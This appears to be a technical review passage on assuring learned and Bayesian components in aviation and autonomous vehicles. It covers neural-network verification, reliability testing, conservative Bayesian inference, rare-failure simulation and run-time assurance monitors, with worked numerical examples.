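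The network's final decision usually comes from an average over the posterior, so Wicker and colleagues also bound that average. Suppose the boxes cover 90% of the posterior, and the probability the network gives to "clear" is between 0.80 and 0.95 in all of them. The weights outside the boxes could give anything from 0 to 1, so the average lies between 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. Because the lower bound is above 0.5, the network is certain to choose "clear".

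### From collision avoidance to traffic signs

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to a data set of turn advisories for collision avoidance. They trained 40 Bayesian neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, and divided the inputs into 1.8 million small boxes. They counted a box as safe if the posterior probability of a correct advisory throughout it was above 98%, and as unsafe if that probability was below 5%.

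About 74% of the boxes were safe, 21% were unsafe and 6% were undecided. The networks' ordinary accuracy was 92%, which means a small change in the input could change many of their correct answers. Strong turns had the lowest share of safe boxes, at 53% for left turns and 55% for right turns, possibly because the training data contained fewer examples. The calculation took 61 hours on four graphics cards and four 24-core processors.

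A box can be unsafe without being a collision risk, because the requirement treats a weak left turn in place of "clear of conflict" as the same failure as a turn towards the other aircraft.

The percentages may also be unreliable. Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes of weights with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, on networks with more than 1,000 weights. By the product formula, five such boxes can hold at most about 2 in 100,000 of the posterior probability, far below the 98% threshold. Either the boxes were wider than stated or the code calculated their probability differently.

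Verification is simpler when the posterior is a finite list of sampled weights, as it is with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The boxes can then shrink to single points, and the method checks each sampled network separately. In the collision-avoidance tests, this reduced the average time to compute a bound from 0.54 to 0.07 seconds. If an aircraft carries a stored set of samples, its behaviour is repeatable and the proof only has to cover the networks it will use in flight.

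The largest network in the 2023 experiments had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two kinds of traffic sign. The method proved the network's decision correct for 54% of 250 test images under brightness changes of up to 2 parts in 255 per pixel. The network was right on only 72% of test images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common signs. Ordinary training raised its accuracy to 98%, but the method could then not prove its decision correct for any of the images.

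The same technique can prove that a network stays uncertain. It proved, for 398 of 400 images of random noise, that no permitted change could make the traffic-sign network give either class a probability above 55%. The published version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* extends the method to networks with four hidden layers and images with more than 16,000 inputs. It reports less success with unfamiliar images that have more structure than noise, though a camera is more likely to capture such images.

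Computing time and the looseness of the bounds both grow roughly with the square of the number of units. Networks big enough to interpret a full camera image are still far too large to verify.

### Fixed weights and random inputs

Another line of research keeps the weights fixed and makes the input random, for instance because the sensor is noisy. The requirement is then

P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η

where X is the random input, f is the network's safety margin and η is the required probability. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, bound this probability by splitting the problem at the network's ReLU units.

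Suppose X follows a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network computes f = 1 − max(0, X). The method first bounds the ReLU function, max(0, X), with one straight line above it and another below it. For X between −3 and 3, the upper line can be 0.5X + 1.5 and the lower line can be zero. The upper line guarantees that f is positive only when X is less than −1, which has a probability of 0.16. With the lower line, f could be positive for every X in the range. The method therefore places the probability that f is positive between 0.16 and 1, which is too wide a range to be useful.

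Splitting at the ReLU solves this example exactly. When X is negative, f equals 1, which contributes a probability of 0.50. When X is positive, f equals 1 − X, which is positive for X below 1 and contributes another 0.34, for a total of 0.84. A large network needs many such splits, so at each step the algorithm works on the case with the widest gap between its bounds.

Wang and Tsiotras compared two versions of BaB-prob with PROVEN, which calculates linear bounds without splitting, and PV, which splits the input space. They added Gaussian noise to inputs and required a probability of at least 95%. The table shows the share of problems each method solved within two minutes on one graphics card. For BaB-prob, it shows the better version's result.

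| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |
| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 9 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 6 s |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| Photographs, 4 layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |

Splitting the input space works well for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, but it fails on images with thousands of inputs. BaB-prob handles images better, although it solved only a third of the problems for the last network.

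In theory, BaB-prob never approves a false claim. In these experiments, however, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case by random sampling, with a stated confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. That is ample for comparing algorithms, but not for supporting a claim about one-in-a-billion failures, because the certificate itself could have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

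Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, improve on plain input splitting by choosing better places to split. They run sample inputs through the network, keep mainly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and use them to divide the input space into boxes called hulls. They then use a linear-bound tool to try to prove each hull entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe hulls is a lower bound on the probability that the network's output is safe, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe hulls is an upper bound.

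On nine ACAS Xu networks, this took between 47 and 386 seconds and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. Simple splitting timed out after two hours on every network. In the best case, the method proved that a network satisfied its requirement with a probability of at least 98.5%, so a violation rate of up to 1 in 65 remained possible. It also found definite faults, proving for another network that at least 2.8% of the input probability violated the requirement.

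The undecided part consists of thousands of tiny hulls along the safety boundary, and their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the method left between 8% and 65% undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of hulls still grows this way in the worst case.

### Bound propagation for controllers

Engineers can avoid choosing an input distribution by proving that a requirement holds for every input in a region. Alpha-beta-CROWN is a widely used tool for this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains it for control engineers.

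The tool first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region and tries again. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once. If the time limit expires first, the result is "unknown".

The tool accepts many operations besides ReLU, including multiplication, sine and softmax, so an engineer can verify a neural controller together with equations for the aircraft's motion. Requirements can also be if-then statements, such as "if the stated probability of a clear runway is below 90%, the controller must command a climb".

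Proving safety over an unlimited time can also help, because it avoids multiplying probabilities from step to step. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. If a controller halves the aircraft's deviation from its flight path each second, the square of the deviation falls to a quarter each second and can serve as this function. If the tool proves that the function decreases throughout a suitable region, an aircraft that starts in the region and cannot leave it must settle towards the path. Li, Zhong and colleagues warn that setting up this condition takes care, because the tool only accepts box-shaped regions and the safe region is usually some other shape.

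The proof applies only to the equations the engineer wrote down, so it does not account for a gust or a delay in the control surfaces if those equations omit it.

### Probabilistic model checking

Linear bounds work well for neural networks. For a whole system that moves between a limited number of states, engineers can use **probabilistic model checking**. They list the states and the probability of each transition, and a program calculates the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state.

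Suppose a navigation sensor develops a fault with a probability of 0.001 each minute. In each minute after that, a monitor catches the fault with probability 0.90, the aircraft enters a dangerous state with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing changes. If p is the probability that a faulty sensor eventually leads to danger, then

p = 0.01 + 0.09p

so p is 0.011. The chance that the sensor becomes faulty during a one-hour flight is about 5.8%, which makes the risk per flight about 6 in 10,000.

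The equation covers every possible sequence of events, so the calculation takes no longer when the fault is rare. If the sensor had a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each minute, a simulation would need 10,000 times as many runs to see the same number of failures. The method can also handle choices with unknown probabilities, such as whether a pilot follows an advisory, by reporting the worst result over all possible choices. Evangelidis and Parker used probabilistic model checking to look for numerical failures in Kalman filters.

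As in the ACAS X table, each added variable multiplies the number of states. The calculation also takes the transition probabilities as given. The example assumes that the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching a fault every minute. If it instead always catches nine kinds of fault in ten and never catches the tenth, up to 10% of faults could lead to danger instead of 1.1%. A model checker would calculate either figure correctly, but its result doesn't show which model describes the monitor.

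### Systems built on Bayesian networks

The simulated encounters used to test ACAS X came from Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with a table of probabilities for each variable. These networks are easier to inspect than Bayesian neural networks because every entry in their tables has a meaning. In a medical network, for example, a doctor can judge whether the probability of breathlessness in a patient with bronchitis looks reasonable.

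*The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems* (Douthwaite, 2018) reports that Bayesian networks already supported medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicle navigation. But Douthwaite found no published work on deploying one in a directly safety-critical role. He argues that existing software standards would miss hazards specific to these networks. For example, a program can read its probability tables and apply Bayes' rule correctly even though the probabilities come from data on the wrong patients.

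Douthwaite sets verification objectives for the data and the model as well as for the computation. He uses sensitivity analysis to identify the variables that matter most. In the engine-fire example, lowering the detector's success rate from 99% to 90% changes the probability of a fire only from 9.0% to 8.3%, but a tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate cuts it to 1%. The false-alarm rate therefore needs much better evidence than the success rate. He rates each variable's criticality by combining its influence with the severity of a mistake. Variables with higher ratings need more evidence, much as airborne software does at a stricter design assurance level.

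He tried the approach on a case study based on a network for monitoring patients in intensive care. The case study shows how engineers could organise the evidence, but not that a system assured this way would fail less often.

### Posterior, input distribution and specification

A proof about a Bayesian neural network depends on the posterior, which is why the guarantee for the simulated puck was higher with variational inference than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the example with one weight, the posterior's standard deviation was 0.5 and the probability of safe behaviour was 96.2%. If an approximation halves the standard deviation to 0.25, the calculated probability rises to 99.98%, although the task and the training data are the same.

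A safety proof for random inputs depends on the distribution assumed for them. The network that computes 1 − max(0, X) has an 84% probability of being safe when X averages 0. If a miscalibrated sensor raises that average to 1, the probability falls to 50%. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, points out that assumptions about input distributions may not hold in practice and that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events. It adds that engineers find such guarantees difficult to combine in systems that contain both AI and conventional software.

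Every proof also depends on its specification. Researchers can write a formula for "no pixel changes by more than 2 parts in 255", but not for "there is a vehicle on the runway". According to the workshop report, robustness research often concentrates on small mathematical changes to images, while real changes come from rain, fog and alterations to the scene. A network could therefore satisfy its specification and still miss a vehicle in the rain.

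The argument for these proofs is that they rule out whole classes of fault. For example, a tool can prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises a descent towards an aircraft below, for any positions and speeds in a given region. The tool checks the finished network, so the proof rules out this fault whether it would have come from bad training data or unlucky starting weights. The proof also doesn't assume an input distribution, so it still holds if traffic changes, as long as the inputs stay in the region.

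A counterexample, such as an input that makes the network turn towards another aircraft, reveals a fault whatever the posterior is, and developers can correct that fault before the network is used in flight.

Engineers then have the smaller question of how often the aircraft will meet conditions outside the verified region. They can investigate this with flight records, and onboard software can check whether each input lies inside the region. For a network with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, the software compares five numbers with their limits. Checking a camera image is much harder because the proofs cover only tiny changes to particular images, so almost every new image will fall outside the verified region.

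## Showing that failures are rare enough

A proof covers only the properties and inputs that engineers can write down, so part of the safety case for any component must come from running it and counting its failures. This works for modest targets such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but testing for aviation's target of one failure in a billion flight hours would take far too long. Bayesian reasoning can shorten the test if the assessor already has good grounds for trusting the component, but those grounds are hard to find when the component learned its task from data.

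### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli's test of more than a million years is for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the regulators' limit. If failures occur at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is ten hours divided by one in a billion, or 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait about that long, on average, for a single unit to fail, but they can shorten the wait by running many units at once.

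| Units on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are too expensive for testers to run more than about ten of them.

Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If it receives one a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing covers the 10 billion hours. But a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing can't go much faster than real flight.

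Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from faults already fixed, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the permitted 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In a database of problems with large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation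 since the last repair.

Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 they need about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. A modest target can be enough for a shutdown system because it has to act only when something goes wrong. The original requirement was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence available at licensing supported only 1 in 1,000, and a re-examination of the plant's safety case found that to be sufficient.

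### What a failure-free record predicts

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms in 1993. Suppose a component has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor gives every failure rate λ the same prior weight. A component with rate λ survives t hours with probability exp(−λt), so the probability that it survives another s hours is

∫ exp(−λ(t + s)) dλ / ∫ exp(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

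When s equals t, this probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the component has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of survival is at least 99% only for about the next 10 hours.

Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts the total operational life of all aircraft of one type at about a billion hours and feasible testing at about 100,000 hours. If the tests show no failures, the formula gives the fleet about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing its life without one.

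The flat prior is very pessimistic about good components, even though it looks neutral. If it spreads the probability evenly over rates from zero to one failure an hour, a rate below one failure in a billion hours has a prior probability of one in a billion. An assessor who uses it starts by assuming that the component almost certainly misses the target. Engineers who have spent years checking a program usually think it is much more likely to meet the target than that.

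### Believing that there are no faults

Rushby's way out is to ask whether the software contains any faults at all. Let p_nf be the assessor's probability that it is free of faults, and let p_F|f be the probability that it fails in a given hour if it is faulty. The probability of surviving n hours is then

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If p_nf is 0.9, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of never having a failure, however long it flies. A component with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would have only a 37% chance of surviving a billion hours.

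But if manufacturers rely on this argument for ten aircraft types, they should expect one of the ten to have faulty software. The formula gives no assurance about that type unless the second term is also well above zero. That term depends on p_F|f, which nobody knows, but the assessor can work out which value makes the prediction worst, given that the software has already run for some time without failing. The table compares these worst-case predictions with those from the flat prior.

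| Period to predict, compared with the failure-free record | Chance of no failure, flat prior | Chance of no failure, p_nf = 0.9, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 97.4% |
| Nine times as long | 10% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 times as long | 0.01% | 90% |

The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because very unreliable software would already have failed and very reliable software will probably survive the next period too.

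Rushby uses this result to argue for introducing an aircraft in stages. Flight tests need to support only the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong, those months add to the evidence for the next six, when more aircraft fly. If something goes wrong, the operators ground the fleet and repair the fault. This keeps the exposure small while the evidence is weak, but passengers on the early flights still bear the risk that the software is faulty.

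### Where the belief could come from

For conventional software, the belief comes from development assurance. One can interpret p_nf as the fraction of all programs developed and checked this carefully that turned out to have no faults.

Littlewood doubts that anyone has good data on this fraction. He finds surprisingly little evidence on how reliable programs from a given process turn out to be, and even good evidence would describe the average program rather than the one under assessment. Later safety records have confirmed engineers' judgements of airliner software, but equally competent engineers approved the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket.

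A learned component lacks even this support. Rushby points out that a trained network comes only with its training data. Even if assessors trusted the network to generalise correctly from those data, they would still need to show that no important situation is missing from them, and Rushby says that nobody really knows how to do this.

Most perception networks are already known to be faulty. If a network misclassifies 1% of its test images, for example, p_nf is zero and only the shrinking second term of the formula remains. Salako and Zhao (2022) likewise say in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that nobody can expect an autonomous vehicle's software to be free of faults.

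Engineers can sometimes attach the belief to a simpler part of the system. Sizewell B has a second, hard-wired shutdown system that is much simpler than the 100,000 lines of code in the first. Littlewood considers what follows if the second might be perfect. Suppose the complex system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails on every demand where the main system fails. The probability that both fail is then

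0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

No feasible test could demonstrate that figure directly, but engineers may be able to support each factor. Multiplying them is valid only if the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect. Littlewood considers this much more plausible than assuming that two imperfect systems fail independently, since a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

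### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who thinks a component is probably very good has to turn that belief into a prior. To apply Bayes' rule, the assessor needs a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, but may be able to justify only one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target". Choosing a convenient distribution that fits the statement adds beliefs the assessor doesn't hold. When the data contain few or no failures, those beliefs can determine the result.

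**Conservative Bayesian inference** considers every prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs and reports the least favourable posterior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company designs its car to be 100 times safer than that, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The method can then be used to calculate how many miles the car must drive without a fatality before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

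Let ε be the design goal, p the human rate and θ the prior confidence of 90%. The least favourable prior puts all of its probability on two rates:

- It puts the 90% exactly at the goal. Lower rates would also satisfy the assessor's statement, but they would fit a fatality-free record better and so raise the final confidence.
- It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. A car with a much higher rate would probably have had a fatal crash during the test, and a car with a lower rate would meet the claim.

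After n fatality-free miles, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

At 69 million miles, a car at the design goal has a 99.2% chance of such a record and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.992 / (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence in the classical sense.

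The saving depends almost entirely on the prior belief. The next table shows how much failure-free operation is needed for 95% confidence. Its last column applies the same formula to an aircraft component with a limit of one failure in a billion hours and a design goal 100 times lower.

| Prior confidence that the design goal is met | Car, miles | Aircraft component, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
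| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 million |
| 94% | 18 million | 195 million |

Conservative Bayesian inference therefore cuts the aircraft test from 3 billion hours to 755 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence. That is still thousands of times more hours than developers can fly before certification. The test becomes short only if the assessor's starting confidence is already close to the 95% that the test is supposed to establish. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal.

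Less demanding targets are much more practical. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle for restricted sites such as farms, with a design goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles. With the same 90% belief, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 miles.

### After a failure or a new version

After one fatality, the worst place for the assessor's 90% becomes the lowest rate that seems possible, because a car with that rate would almost never have a fatal crash, so the crash is strong evidence against it. Zhao and colleagues set this lowest rate at 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for accidents such as a burst tyre. By their theorem, the car then needs about 1.56 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. If the lowest rate were 1 in 10¹² instead, the car would need about 920 million. The choice between these rates changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles,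 although no road test could measure either of them.

Retraining a learned component raises a similar problem, because the old record belongs to a different version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse, instead of a direct belief that it meets the design goal. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

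The prior that minimises confidence in a limit isn't the one that maximises the expected number of accidents, so an assessor needs to work out the worst-case prior separately for each question. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

### Correlated tests and incomplete records

These calculations assume that each mile or demand is an independent trial. But failures may cluster, for example when a vehicle drives into fog and makes several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, so that the assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation.

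Surprisingly, even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can make a long run of successes reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. The assessor also gives a 5% probability (an invented figure) to the worst kind of correlation, in which the system either passes every test or fails every test. One prior that fits these beliefs gives about 90% confidence in the claim after 35,000 successes, but only 9% after 500,000.

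Even a good system, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, should fail about five times in 500,000 tests. A perfect record is better explained by tests that couldn't reveal the failures, perhaps because they were too easy or because the program that checks the answers was broken. A few isolated failures would count against that explanation, so they can eventually leave the assessor more confident than an unbroken run of successes would.

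Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might be free of faults, since that would also explain a perfect record. But it may still fall short of certainty. With a 70% prior belief that the software is fault-free and the same 5% doubt, confidence can never exceed about 93%. Learned components don't have this protection because they are rarely candidates for being fault-free.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much the exact shape of a prior matters. With a flat prior, 4,602 successful demands are enough to predict a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior with the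 same three probabilities requires 46,861 demands. About nine-tenths of those demands guard against prior shapes that an assessor may have no reason to rule out.

After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. For some sets of partial beliefs, no later run of successes can restore the prediction. With the same target, this happens if the top range starts above about 2 in 10,000 instead of at 1 in 10,000. The assessor has then not distinguished a failure rate just above that boundary from a much higher one.

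Records may also omit what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that either lets a vehicle carry out its planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses.

With a flat prior and independent decisions, two misses in 50,000 give 95% confidence that the monitor misses a danger in no more than about 1.3 of every 10,000 decisions. If the log records only "four errors", all four might have been misses, and the limit rises to about 1.8 in 10,000. Both limits are far above one in a billion. They are also averages over all decisions, including the easy ones. If only 500 of the 50,000 decisions called for an intervention, two misses mean the monitor failed in 1 of every 250 dangerous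 situations.

Salako and Muhammad find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from coarse data even when they try to use them conservatively, so treating every unknown error as a miss may not be safe. Labelling the errors is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to work out what the vehicle would have done without braking before they can call it a false alarm. The 2026 calculations assume that these labels are correct.

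Salako and Muhammad also describe how Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply conservative Bayesian inference to staged deployment. As in Rushby's proposal for aircraft, they predict safe operation only over a limited future period and extend the prediction as the record grows. Assessors therefore don't have to prove in advance that the system will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they still need a prior belief they can defend for the first stage.

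### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can provide far more operating experience than roads and runways can. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's autonomous cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 and more than 10 billion in simulation. But if engineers choose conditions at random, they waste most simulated runs, because nothing goes wrong in them.

**Importance sampling** concentrates runs where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. Suppose a camera system on a landing aircraft fails to find the runway whenever the approach angle is below 2°. In service, the angle follows a Gaussian with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.25°. (The figures are invented.) The boundary is four standard deviations below the mean, so the system fails on about 3.2 approaches in 100,000.

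Engineers who draw angles from this distribution need about 7 million runs to estimate the failure probability to within 7%. If they centre the simulated angles on 2° instead, about half the runs fail. They then weight each failure by the angle's probability density in service divided by its density in the simulation. A failure at 2° counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at 1.9° as 0.00007. The average over all runs is again about 3.2 in 100,000, but 1,000 runs are enough for the same precision.

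In this example the engineers already know where the failures are. Bayesian safety validation, which Robert Moss, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for them with a Gaussian process:

1. Run the simulator under a few conditions and record whether the system fails.
2. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the chance of failure under every other condition.
3. Choose new conditions where the prediction is uncertain, near the predicted boundary between success and failure, or inside a predicted failure region.
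4. Repeat, then use importance sampling to estimate the overall failure probability from the predictions.

They demonstrated the method on a neural network that detects runways in images. Adaptive stress testing, used on ACAS X, looks for likely paths to a failure, while this method also estimates how often failures happen across the whole set of conditions. This method can miss a small failure region between the tested conditions, such as a single sun angle at which a reflection blinds the camera. The Gaussian process may predict success there with high confidence.

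The estimate also depends on how often each condition occurs in service, which the simulator can't measure. In the approach-angle example, raising the standard deviation from 0.25° to 0.3° increases the failure probability to 43 in 100,000, and lowering it to 0.2° reduces the probability to 3 in 10 million. These estimates differ by a factor of about 1,500, although the camera system and its failure boundary are the same.

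Measuring the standard deviation on real approaches would narrow this range but, as with navigation errors, could miss rare conditions. If one approach in 1,000 is badly flown, and the standard deviation among those is 1°, they alone add 16 failures per 100,000 approaches, five times the original estimate.

Simulation can still contribute to the prior belief required for conservative Bayesian inference. But if an assessor sees a 10% chance that the simulator misrepresents fog or badly flown approaches in a way that hides dangerous failures, simulated runs alone can't justify more than 90% confidence in the design goal. Even with 90% confidence, the aircraft component in the earlier table would still have to fly 755 million hours without failure.

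## Monitors, backup controllers and vetoes on dangerous actions

If engineers can't show that a learned controller fails rarely enough, they can try to keep its failures from doing harm. In **run-time assurance**, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and hands control to a trusted backup before the aircraft gets into danger. The limiter on the neural network in NASA's F-15 was a simple version of this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safeguards because engineers cannot anticipate before deployment every situation that a learned system will meet.

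Run-time assurance is most convincing when ordinary instruments can measure the danger and a simple manoeuvre can avoid it. In such cases, Bayesian methods help set the safety margins. Protection is weaker when the monitor relies on a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, because that estimate can be low even when the network's output is wrong.

### A monitor and a pull-up

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture, in which a verified monitor switches between a high-performance primary controller that engineers have not fully verified and a verified backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

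Suppose a neural network is flying an aircraft that is descending at 120 ft per second. (The figures are invented.) The backup needs one second to roll the wings level, during which the aircraft loses 120 ft. It then pulls up at 32 ft per second squared, which costs another 120² / (2 × 32) = 225 ft. With a required clearance of 100 ft, the backup needs 445 ft in total. Once a second, the system goes through these steps:

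1. The network proposes a command, such as continuing the descent.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's height and descent rate one second later.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

At 580 ft, continuing the descent would bring the aircraft to 460 ft, so the monitor allows it. At 460 ft, continuing would bring it to 340 ft, so the backup controller takes over and the aircraft levels out at 115 ft.

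The **recoverable set** contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. It depends on speed as well as height. At a descent rate of 200 ft per second, for example, the backup would need 925 ft. If the aircraft starts in this set, the monitor allows only commands that keep it there, and the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. This holds whatever the network does, so engineers don't need to know how often it fails.

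They do need accurate measurements of height and speed, a correct model of the pull-up, and a working monitor and backup. NASA's guidance on run-time assurance requires engineers to establish trust in the whole scheme before using it.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks the backup controller's plan during operation instead of verifying the controller in advance. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that can return control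 to the neural network and retrain it during operation.

### Measuring the danger or asking the network

A monitor can check the aircraft's physical state or the uncertainty in the network's output, and these two checks catch different failures.

A network that steers an aircraft by estimating its distance from the runway's centreline could measure from a line at the runway's edge instead. It might then estimate the distance as 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, when the true distance is 9 m. A monitor that reacts only to standard deviations above 1 m would not intervene, but one that uses satellite navigation to check whether the aircraft is more than 5 m from the centreline would stop it.

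In a patch of fog, the uncertainty monitor may give the backup more time than the satellite-based monitor, which reacts only after the aircraft has drifted. The network's standard deviation may rise while the aircraft is still on the centreline.

Either monitor may miss a stationary vehicle on the runway. Satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position but no information about obstacles, and a network that has missed the vehicle may output high confidence that the runway is clear.

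Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional means from guards that depend on machine learning. Their example of a conventional guard keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect that the aircraft is leaving the block, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs to know where other vehicles and pedestrians are. If a learned system supplies that information and gets it wrong, checking the car's planned movements against it does no good.

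A physical monitor can also use Bayesian uncertainty. In the pull-up example, the navigation system might use a filter and an overbound, like those described for satellite navigation, to bound its height error at 50 ft. The monitor then adds 50 ft to the height the backup needs and switches to it at 495 ft instead of 445 ft. This is sounder than relying on a network's own uncertainty to reveal its mistakes, because engineers can check the bound against measured navigation errors.

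### The value of independence

A monitor reduces risk only if it works when the primary controller fails. Suppose the primary fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the rate of unprotected failures is

0.0001 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million per hour

Now suppose that a tenth of the primary's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The rate is then about

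0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 per hour

which is a hundred times higher. Making the monitor better at catching the other failures would hardly change this figure. To reach one in a billion, the shared cause could account for no more than 1 in 100,000 of the primary's failures.

Even the monitor's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to establish by testing. For 95% confidence, engineers need to see the primary controller fail about 3,000 times without the monitor missing a failure. If the controller fails once every 10,000 flight hours, that would take 30 million flight hours. Engineers can create failures artificially, but the test then covers only the kinds of failure they thought of.

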